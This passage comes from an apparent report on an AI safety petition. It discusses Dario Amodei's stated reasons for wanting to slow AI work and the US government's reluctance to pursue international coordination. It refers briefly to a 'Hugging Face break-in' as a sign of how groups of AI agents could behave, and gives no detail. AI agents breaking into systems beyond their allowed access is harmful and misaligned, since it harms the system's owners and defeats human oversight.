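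*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarised Amodei's two reasons for changing his view: AI systems had begun to help build better AI systems, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He did not cite the petition as a reason. He had signed it and OpenAI had helped write it, so the executives' views may have influenced the petition as much as it influenced them. Internal records from August and September could show whether leaders cited the signatures when they decided to slow some of their work.

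The US government does not appear to have started the international effort that the petition requested. One reader of Mowshowitz's article had predicted this, arguing that open letters work when employees put pressure on their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought public statements by experts made it politically safer for officials to consider more options. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and contrasts this with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, whose cooperation an international effort would probably need.
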